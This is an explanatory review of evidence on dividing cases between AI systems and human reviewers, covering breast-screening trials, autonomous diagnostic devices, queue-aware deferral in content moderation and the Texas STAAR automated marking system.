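The best evidence on dividing cases between AI and doctors comes from breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1 in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis. A large randomised trial has tested an AI that decides which mammograms need a second radiologist. Researchers have also tested AI that would clear some mammograms without a radiologist, but in the main studies radiologists read those mammograms too. Outside breast screening, a few devices are allowed to give a result that no doctor reviews.

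### One radiologist or two

The randomised MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

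*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

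| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a 20% increase, the researchers' preset limit, but doesn't establish a reduction.

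Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found a round later. Some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase.

At least one person read every mammogram, and the 7.2% that scored 10 needed a second reader. In Raghu and colleagues' terms, the trial automated nothing (α = 0) and varied only the number of readings per case, kₓ. The trial is therefore strong evidence for dividing human effort unevenly among cases, but it did not test whether AI should decide any case by itself.

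It also can't separate the effect of uneven effort from the effect of the AI's advice. Radiologists saw the risk score before reading the mammogram, which Hernström and colleagues intended as a "beneficial bias" that would make them slower to recall women with low scores and more careful with high ones. The radiologists did not recall every woman the software flagged. It marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of those women.

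*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when a Danish programme used AI in routine screening, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme could explain some of these differences.

### AI as the second reader

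Another way to save readings is to replace one of the two radiologists with AI for every woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using stored mammograms from 50,000 women at two centres in London. They kept the first human reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with a Google system's. In UK screening, disagreements between readers are settled by arbitration, which some centres also use to review every proposed recall. In the study, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed it, and their decisions did not affect any woman's care.

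The arrangement with AI found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. Both detection rates look low because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have seen. The AI could not handle 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as breast implants, so they would still need two human readers. With these women included, human readings fell by 46%.

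Arbitrations rose by 53%, because the AI and the human disagreed more often than two humans did. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, total reading time still fell by about 40%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, compared with 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

The arbitrators also discarded much of the AI's contribution. Before arbitration, at least one member of the human-AI pair had flagged 32% of the future interval cancers, compared with 15% for two humans. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Warren and colleagues suggest making the AI's reasons clearer, which might help, but the arbitrators' scepticism was sometimes justified. Experts could locate the cancer in 84 of the women,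 and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those.

In two prospective studies that Hernström and colleagues cite, from Sweden and Hungary, one radiologist with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. According to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*, the UK is preparing a prospective trial called EDITH, which will compare several AI tools at 30 sites. In all these designs, at least one person reads every mammogram.

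AI can also direct extra effort to cases that people have already cleared. In a UK study called GEMINI, two humans read every mammogram, and the AI could then flag cleared cases for another review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) reports that it flagged 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The extra reviews led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 122 reviews. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 women, including 10 of the 11 with cancer, so the other 449 reviews led to only one diagnosis. A programme short of readers might reasonably choose the stricter threshold.

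### Mammograms that only the AI would read

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, came closer to delegation. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software that tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. The software also alerted radiologists who were about to clear a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every mammogram and chose for each one whether to use the software.

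After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated a detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

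Across the whole study, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal, and 45 of them had cancer. Automating the mammograms tagged normal would have spared about 67 healthy women a recall for each cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall, and many people would say well over 67 times worse. Automation would also have saved radiologists time, though less than the share of mammograms automated suggests, because they already read the ones tagged normal faster, in 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for the others. In the group using AI, automating 59% of the mammograms would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

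The count of 45 may be too low, because some radiologists could see the tag. Radiologists without the software found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 mammograms that it would have tagged normal, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The groups were not randomly assigned and the numbers are small, but the tag may have made some radiologists less careful. The rate among those who could not see the tag is the safer estimate of what automation would miss.

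The Spanish AITIC trial was designed to test automation. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* summarises the results, which Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues published in 2026. The trial applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. Under the first, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the second, the AI system Transpara cleared every examination that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations, or 63.6%. No woman depended on that decision, because two radiologists also read her examination under the first strategy.

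The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. The AI strategy recalled 5.5% of women, however, compared with 4.8%, and failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. Its effects on detection came from two separate changes:

- **Clearing examinations without a reader** missed 11 cancers that the standard strategy found.
- **Giving radiologists AI support on the rest** found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, and missed 13 that it found.

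Automation therefore reduced detection slightly, but the support increased it by more. A programme that used the same support but had radiologists read every examination might have found up to 11 more cancers, with about 39,800 more readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. Nine of the 11 were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles, so a different cut-off might suit programmes that use it.

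The trial can't show what happens to women whose cancers both strategies missed. Stored data from Norway suggest how many such women there may be. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined the 70% of mammograms that an AI scored as lowest risk. The table compares the cancers in the groups that AI would have cleared.

| Study | Share cleared | Known cancers among them | Per 1,000 cleared |
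|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, readers without the software | 53% | 25 | 0.23 |
| AITIC | 64% | 11 | 0.55 |
| Norway, found at screening | 70% | 107 | 0.15 |
| Norway, including interval cancers | 70% | 732 | 1.03 |

The last row counts every cancer diagnosed, including 625 interval cancers that two radiologists had also missed. Radiologists found only about 15% of the known cancers in this low-risk group, so the number they found is a poor measure of how many women with cancer an AI would clear. Two readings each for some 712,000 mammograms amount to about 13,000 readings per cancer found, compared with about 104 among the other 30%, so splitting readings evenly across mammograms wastes effort.

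### Delegation on stored scans

Before the live studies, researchers used old records to simulate dividing cases between doctors and AI. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues introduced decision referral, the approach later used in PRAIM. The AI decided the cases that looked clearly normal or clearly suspicious and referred the rest to a radiologist. The researchers set the thresholds for clearing and flagging cases on separate data. With the thresholds in the main example, the AI wrongly cleared 3% of cancers as normal and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy women as suspicious.

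The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist on mammograms from sites that had not supplied training data. Decision referral still raised the radiologist's detection rate by 2.6 percentage points and the share of healthy women correctly cleared by 1.0 point, while automating 63% of the readings. Raghu and colleagues had predicted this result for an algorithm that is less accurate than humans on average.

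PRAIM only partly tested the approach, because radiologists made the final decision on both the cases the AI considered normal and those it considered suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. If the AI had automatically recalled all 2,233 women, most of them would probably have been healthy. Clearing normal cases is therefore much closer to practical use than automatic recall.

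CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, came closer to the triage score because it also estimated human error. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the doctor's decision and the correct answer. From these it estimates whether the AI or the doctor was more often right in each range of scores, and it delegates cases in the ranges where the doctor did better. A setting determines how it weighs misses against false alarms.

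On stored UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. It also reduced false positives in tuberculosis screening, but for only three of the five commercial AI systems tested. MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC used simpler rules based on the AI's score alone, so they support delegating cases by risk but don't show whether estimating human error would improve delegation in practice.

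In eye screening, doctors can review only a program's positive results and leave the negative ones unchecked. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) studied a program called IDx-DR in primary care. The program alone detected 95.5% of patients with more than mild disease, but correctly cleared only 60.3% of the others. When retina specialists reviewed its positive results, the share correctly cleared rose to 98.2% and the share detected did not change.

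The gain in correct clearances is plausible, but the combined detection rate is harder to interpret. Specialists reading the photographs remotely without the program detected only 69.5% of patients with disease. Reviewing positive results can only remove detections, so the specialists must have confirmed every true case that the program flagged. The two rates probably come from somewhat different sets of patients. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the program's detection rate ran from 86.7% to 100%.

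Researchers are still developing new delegation systems on stored images. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AT-CXR*, tested a system that examines a chest X-ray for fluid in the lungs, runs further checks if it is unsure, and may pass the case to a person. One version was 95.3% accurate when its suggestions on the delegated cases counted as answers. But the test set was balanced between images with and without fluid, which is rare among real patients. If the system is correct for 95% of patients with fluid and 95% of those without, and only 2% of patients have fluid, about 7 in 10 of its positive answers will be wrong.

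### Devices with permission to decide alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR as the first device of its kind to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. A worker in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's retinas. If the program detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another screening in 12 months, and no specialist sees the photographs.

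In the trial that supported the authorisation, the program detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. It decided alone that 581 of the 819 patients, or 71%, needed no specialist, and was wrong about 25 of them. A miss rate of one in eight is not small, but many patients would otherwise have no eye examination that year. The trial did not compare the program with the doctors a clinic might otherwise use, so it doesn't provide the human error rate needed for a triage score.

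The authorisation also limits the program to adults with diabetes who have not already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics should not use it for patients who are pregnant or have symptoms such as persistent vision loss. Under these rules, some cases go to a human because of facts about the patient, before anyone takes a photograph. The regulator also requires makers of such software to supply evidence of clinical performance and training for the people who operate it.

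ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, automates chest X-ray reporting more narrowly. It obtained European certification in 2022 to report only the X-rays it is highly confident are normal, and it passes all others to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested such a program on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It could have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the full set. It wrongly cleared about 1% of the abnormal ones, whereas radiologists' original reports had missed more than a quarter of them.

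The program automated few cases and made few mistakes on them. It automated few partly because the X-rays came from a hospital, where 72% were abnormal. A clinic that mostly sees healthy people should be able to automate more, but it would need its own test of the miss rate.

A device certificate doesn't override the rules of a screening programme. Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each screening mammogram, and the UK programme also requires two human readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that the UK programme's computer system could not automatically record an AI's result and required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not supply. Replacing even one reader would therefore require new guidelines and new software.

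*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) reported that autonomous reporting was not yet in use on the scale that one of its scenarios envisaged. Some readers who responded to the scenarios considered the European Union's AI Act an obstacle, saying that it requires a radiologist to sign off reports. The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, which does not obviously mean that a doctor must approve every image. Liability may be as important in practice, since somebody has to answer for a mistake on an image that no doctor saw.

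### What stored images do not reveal

Many studies of stored images exclude unusable ones, which clinics cannot do. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed a Google system in Thailand that rejected 21% of the photographs nurses took, partly because of poor lighting. In the trial behind its authorisation, IDx-DR could grade about 96% of patients, but in Dow and colleagues' clinics it could grade only 62.5%, while specialists could grade 93.1%. A clinic that planned its staffing from the trial would have expected about 4 patients in 100 to need another kind of examination, but nearly 38 would have needed one.

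Thresholds can also fail when the AI still ranks cases well. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 current cases at 12 London sites, without affecting care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, the system recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recommended it for 3.8% and 5.3%. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

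Throughout, the AI separated cancers from normal mammograms about as well as it had in the old data, with an AUC of 0.98. A developer who monitored only AUC would have seen no change, even though the arbitrators would have had far more cases than planned. Equipment may be one cause, since on stored mammograms the system recalled 10.9% of women examined with a newer machine and 6.3% of those examined with an older model from the same manufacturer. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, and with so few cancers it takes a long time to tell a real change from noise.

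The same problem occurred with a different product, Transpara, whose makers had set it to put roughly a tenth of mammograms at each of its ten scores. In the Swedish MASAI results, only 7.2% scored 10. In the Spanish AITIC results, 36.4% scored 8 or more instead of the expected 30%, so radiologists had about a fifth more examinations to read. When the mix of patients changes, an organisation can keep either its cut-off or its workload fixed, but not both.

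### Whether doctors lose skill

Automation may make doctors worse at the cases they still decide. Beger and colleagues distinguish trainees who never acquire a skill, doctors who lose a skill they had, and people who learn wrong habits from a flawed AI. This concern is greatest for delegation because radiologists learn what cancer looks like partly by reading thousands of normal images.

The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out such growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

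A drop of six percentage points would be serious if the AI caused it, but changes in patients or workload could account for part of the drop, because the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. The AI also advised doctors on every patient, whereas under delegation doctors don't see some patients at all. The effect might be smaller under delegation, because doctors would still decide the remaining cases, or larger, because they would see fewer ordinary cases.

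In AITIC, about 21 of every 1,000 examinations that radiologists read under the AI strategy contained known cancers, compared with 8 per 1,000 when they read every examination. Radiologists using this strategy would see nearly as many cancers but far fewer normal breasts. This might keep them alert or make them too ready to recall healthy women.

MASAI could not have detected a loss of skill. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they all kept practising unaided reading. If AI had made them worse at it, the control group's results would have been worse too, and AI would have looked better by comparison. To measure the effect, a trial would have to assign whole groups of radiologists to one method for several years and then test them all without AI.

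## What happens when reviewers are few, slow or tired?

A mammogram can usually wait a day for a radiologist, but a post that incites violence does harm for as long as it stays up, and a mistaken takedown harms the author until someone restores the post. When cases wait in a queue, the harm from delegating one more depends on how many are already in it. A fixed confidence cut-off doesn't change with the length of the queue, so it delegates too many cases when reviewers are busy and too few when they are idle.

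### How a backlog should move the cut-off

If a team of moderators can review 100 posts an hour and the algorithm delegates 110, the backlog grows by 10 posts every hour. Delays rise steeply even before delegations reach the team's capacity. In the standard textbook model, where posts arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from delegation to decision is 1/(100 − a) hours, where a is the number of posts delegated per hour. That is 6 minutes when a is 90 and an hour when a is 99, so delegating 10% more posts makes the average time ten times as long.

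Suppose a surge has left b posts waiting, and the algorithm goes back to delegating 90 an hour. The backlog then shrinks by 10 posts an hour, so the team needs b/10 hours to clear it. If the algorithm delegates one extra post now, the queue is one post longer throughout that time, which adds b/10 hours to the total waiting time. The extra post itself waits only b/100 hours. The other nine tenths of the added time falls on posts that arrive later, each of which waits 36 seconds longer.

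Suppose also that an hour of waiting is as bad as a hundredth of a mistake, and that moderators are always right. Chow's rule then applies with a delegation cost of b/1,000 errors, and the cut-off depends on the backlog:

| Posts waiting | Hours to clear the backlog | Waiting added by one more post | Delegate if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 hours | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 hours | 90% |
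| 300 | 30 | 30 hours | 70% |

These cut-offs are somewhat too low, because a lower cut-off also sends fewer new posts to the queue, which then clears sooner. But they are right to fall as the queue grows. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) proved in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best cut-off does the same in a similar model. In each round of their main experiments, one question arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. The penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.25 for consulting an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Without the waiting penalty, the system should delegate whenever the algorithm is less than 75% likely to be right. With it, their formulas give a cut-off for the last question of a run of 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four questions are waiting, and 9% if seven are.

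### Posts that stay up or come down while they wait

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a queue in which every waiting case already has a provisional decision. When a post arrives, the algorithm decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to add it to the review queue. The post keeps that status until a moderator confirms or reverses it. People view each post only for a limited time, so a review after that has no effect.

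According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically delegate posts whose expected harm lies between two fixed thresholds. This rule ignores the backlog and uses only the average harm of similar posts. Suppose that in one group, half the posts do 1 unit of harm for every hour they stay up and half do 1 unit of good. In a second group, one post in ten does 20 units of harm per hour and the rest do 5 units of good. The first group averages zero and the second does 2.5 units of good on average, so two thresholds close to zero would delegate only the first. But without review, the first group loses 0.5 units per post per hour compared with perfect decisions, and the second, if the platform leaves it up, loses 2. Reviewing a post from the second group would therefore prevent four times as much loss on average, even though this rule would not delegate it.

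Lykouris and Weng propose estimating how much loss a post would cause over its lifetime if nobody reviewed it. The algorithm delegates the post to a moderator if this loss, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The threshold for delegating therefore rises in a surge and falls when moderators catch up. Moderators take their next post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how fast they can review that type.

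The main guarantee limits how far this rule can fall short of an ideal plan with the same number of moderators but no delay before a review. If the algorithm decides everything alone, or sends everything to moderators, the average shortfall can grow in proportion to how long posts stay visible. Under the proposed rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay visible 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit becomes only about 10 times as large. The guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing change unpredictably, and no rule without random choices can do better than the square root in general. It doesn't predict the size of losses on a real platform. The rule did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion, but only in simulations, and the model assumes that moderators never err.

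Real platforms have very little reviewer time per post. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for April to June 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer per month. If each reviewer decided one post a minute for 160 hours a month, together they would cover about 0.24% of the posts. At this scale, staffing largely determines how many posts the platform can delegate, so the useful question is which posts to send to reviewers.

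### Learning from the cases that people decide

A moderator's decision settles one post and also provides information for training the algorithm to handle similar ones. Meta, Facebook's owner, says it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. If the system delegates only where a review would improve the current decision, it can end up with too little of this information.

Suppose a new slang term appears in 10,000 posts, and the algorithm wrongly removes them all at a loss of 0.1 units each. If the delay from each review causes a loss of 0.2 units, no single review seems worthwhile. But if 100 reviews are enough to show that the term is harmless, they cause a loss of 20 units and prevent one of almost 1,000.

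Bandit algorithms, a standard family of trial-and-error learning methods, usually handle uncertainty by using the most optimistic estimate of each option that the data allow. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough here, because it still counts only a review's benefit for the post being reviewed. Their learning version adds a separate queue for posts whose reviews would give the algorithm the most information. Moderators review posts in this queue first, but it holds only one at a time so that learning cannot take up all their time. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to assigning some staff permanently to labelling, since those staff could not help during a surge.

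Saketos and colleagues address a related problem, in which a system stops delegating too early. Suppose an algorithm is right on 60% of a certain kind of question, but experts happen to confirm its first five answers, which has about an 8% chance. A system that used the observed 100% as its estimate would stop delegating such questions, and would then never get the evidence that the estimate was wrong. Their method instead uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy. In a run of 100,000 questions, it counts five confirmed answers out of five as an accuracy of only about 6%, so it keeps delegating these questions until it has much more evidence. It still delegates less when experts have a backlog.

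They tested this on mathematics and medical questions with small Qwen language models. Each model answered a question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the medical questions, this confidence poorly predicted whether the answer was right. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model in the main comparison was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

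On the medical questions, a system that used these shares without correcting them had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning system. On mathematics, where the shares were more informative, it did about as well as the main version of the learning method. The ratios are large partly because they leave out the losses that even the best possible policy would incur, so total losses differed by much less. When experts could not answer at once, taking account of the queue generally helped a lot. All the experts were simulated, and they were always right.

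### When reviewers leave or tire

Reviewers also go off shift, and the ones who remain may get worse. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* covers both situations. The system knows who is available for each case, and learns only whether the option it chose was right. To keep learning about the other options, it sometimes chooses at random. Under the paper's assumptions, its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same kind, but under the basic guarantee, halving the remaining gap takes about eight times as many cases.

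The paper gives fatigue as a reason for letting experts' accuracy change, but its theory sets the pattern of changes before the system makes any choices. In this theory, an expert can tire at times fixed in advance, as the radiologists in Mou and colleagues' example seemed to during the morning, but not because the system sent too many cases. The two queue models assume that people are always right, so they leave out fatigue.

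If reviewing tires people, however, queue length can be a misleading guide to how many cases to delegate. Suppose an algorithm errs on 12% of borderline posts, while a moderator errs on 8% of the first 200 in a shift and 16% of the next 100. Delegating the first 200 prevents 8 errors, and delegating the next 100 adds 4. The system should stop delegating after 200 posts, even if the moderator is free and nothing is waiting, whereas a rule based only on the backlog would delegate more. To set such a limit, an organisation needs to know how its own staff's accuracy changes with workload, which it cannot learn from simulations that assume perfect experts.

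### How Texas marks its written answers

Since December 2023, a computer program has marked written answers in the Texas state exams, called STAAR, and passed some to people. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to mark at least 25% of the answers in English, and their mark replaces the program's. People mark all answers in Spanish.

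The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in reading and writing. People marked about 28% of them, for the reasons listed in the table.

| Why a person marked the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Unusual wording or marks | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

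The program delegates an answer to a person if its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that question. The share delegated for low confidence was well above a tenth because the agency retrained the program during marking and delegated an answer if either version had low confidence in it. On one seventh-grade essay question, the share was 24%.

The confidence measure does find answers on which people are more useful. The next table shows how often two human markers agreed and how often the program matched the final human mark. The first two rows are averages over 16 questions.

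| Short answers | Two people agreed | Program matched the human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random check, all questions | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence, all questions | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Low confidence, a ninth-grade editing question | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Low confidence, a tenth-grade reading question | 76.6% | 59.6% |

On a typical answer, the program matched the human mark slightly more often than two people matched each other, but on low-confidence answers it did so less often. Sending people the least confident tenth of answers to every question fixes the workload but lets the risk of error vary between questions. On the ninth-grade question, the program agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other even when it was least confident, so the 75,000 human readings of those answers probably achieved little. More readings should have gone to the tenth-grade question, the only one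 on which the program fell short of human agreement in the random check as well (79.5% against 84.1%). Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, but these results suggest that the agency could use its markers better by setting a different cut-off for each question.

Expert markers also read about 65,000 answers that the program had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and gave nearly all of them zero. The agency is considering whether to stop delegating these answers. Their triage score is close to zero because people and the program almost always agree on them.

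The agency also uses the randomly checked answers to retrain the program on the current year's exam. Because human marking was slow, only 29% of the randomly chosen short answers and 17% of the essays were ready in time for retraining, and only 6% were ready for one tenth-grade essay question. The early marks also came mainly from answers on which two people had agreed, perhaps because disagreements had to wait for an expert, so the program was retrained mostly on the easier cases. The agency wants faster human marking so that it can retrain earlier. Unlike a social media platform, Texas can mark every answer again with the retrained program before anyone sees a result.

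### Disputed marks

School leaders first objected to a rise in zeros. The agency told NBC DFW that a new marking guide caused the rise because it gives zero to any off-topic answer, even a grammatically perfect one. Leaders in Dallas and Fort Worth replied that their students were improving on other tests.

The random check cannot fully settle this because it leaves out essays that fixed rules automatically score as zero, which never go to a human marker. In spring 2024, about 10% of essays received such a zero, for example because they had eight words or fewer or copied at least 80% of their text. Most of these zeros may well be right, but human markers could test that with little extra work by marking a small random sample of them.

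A former marker worried, in The Austin Chronicle, that the program would give flowery essays too low a mark. A person will mark such an essay if the program's confidence in its mark is low, but if the mark is wrong and the confidence is high, the essay has only about a one in ten chance of reaching a person, through the random check.

Schools and parents can ask for a human to mark an answer again, for a fee that the state waives if the mark changes. Requests about reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, or about one for every five requests. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests came back with higher scores, which moved seven students from failing to passing, according to Longview News-Journal's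 *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

These figures do not show that the program marks worse than people. People gave 42% of the marks that were later raised in 2026. In 2024, people marked about 28% of all answers. If they also marked about 28% of the disputed answers, their marks were raised at nearly twice the rate of the program's. This may be because people mark more of the borderline answers.

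A second opinion would also change many marks even if both markers were equally good. With the low-confidence answers removed, the 2024 averages suggest that two people would disagree on about one in seven of the remaining short answers, and a person and the program on about one in ten. Schools also have good reason to pick students just below a pass for a second marking. A platform that counts how many removals it reverses on appeal has a similar problem, because the count depends on who appeals and leaves out most of the harmful posts the platform left up.

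Human marking is so expensive that the state cannot easily do without delegation. An agency spokesperson told Menchaca that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that, in one appeal, the Arlington school district paid more than $170,000 for the state to re-mark 4,300 tests by hand, or about $40 each. The district's overall rating rose from 76 to 77, though several schools gained a full letter grade.

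Texas has since added a delegation rule that depends on what is at stake. The Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events* explains that, from December 2025, the state automatically re-marks a student's essay if the student is within one point of the next performance level. The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* says that a state law requires automatic human re-marking from the 2027–28 school year, and that the agency started early. This is a sensible use of scarce markers, because a one-point error matters most to students near a boundary. It also helps students whose schools would not pay for a rescore. But students who are just above a boundary because of a generous mark get no second reading, so the rule will tend to raise results even if the original marks were right on average.

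## Does delegation still help when the AI is much more accurate than the people?

In most of the tests described so far, the algorithm and the people were about equally accurate. On many tasks, AI is now much more accurate than anyone an organisation could afford to consult. Delegation helps less on these tasks because the AI makes fewer errors, and people would make many of the same ones. How much it can still help depends on how often people are right where the AI is wrong, and on whether a system can identify those cases in advance.

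### The most that delegation can add

Delegating a case prevents an error only if the AI would have got it wrong and the human gets it right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of such cases the opportunity. They call the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong the risk. A perfect rule would delegate every case of the first kind and none of the second, so:

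> best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

When the AI is more accurate than the people, delegation can improve on full automation only in cases that the AI gets wrong and a person gets right. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, delegation can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and by less if people make some of the same mistakes. That gain may still be worthwhile if each error is a missed cancer.

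Like ideal triage on the eye photographs, this ceiling usually can't be fully reached, because it includes cases that people get right by luck, which no rule can predict.

The choice between following the AI and following the person affects accuracy only in cases where exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right in three quarters of these cases, a delegation rule has to choose correctly more than 75% of the time to do better than always following the AI. This threshold rises as the AI's advantage grows.

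### A test in which the AI was well ahead

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,886 questions from nine collections, covering science, long reading passages, logic puzzles, factual research and spotting deception by an AI assistant. They chose tasks on which AI does much better than people without special training. The AI's answer was the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The human answer was the majority view of three people, drawn from 420 participants recruited online, who could search the web.

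The delegation tests left out one collection of 300 questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the other 1,586 questions to recalibrate confidence and set cut-offs, and the remaining 952 to measure the results. The numbers of right answers in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Right answers out of 952 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 475 |
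| AI alone | 68.9% | 656 |
| Best delegation rule | 69.3% | 660 |
| Perfect delegation rule | 77.8% | 741 |

The last row adds the 8.9% of questions that only the people got right to the AI's 68.9%. This sum is valid only if both figures cover the same questions, and they appear to. The counts that Xu and colleagues give for individual collections are consistent with 8.9% of the 952 test questions but too small for 8.9% of all 1,586.

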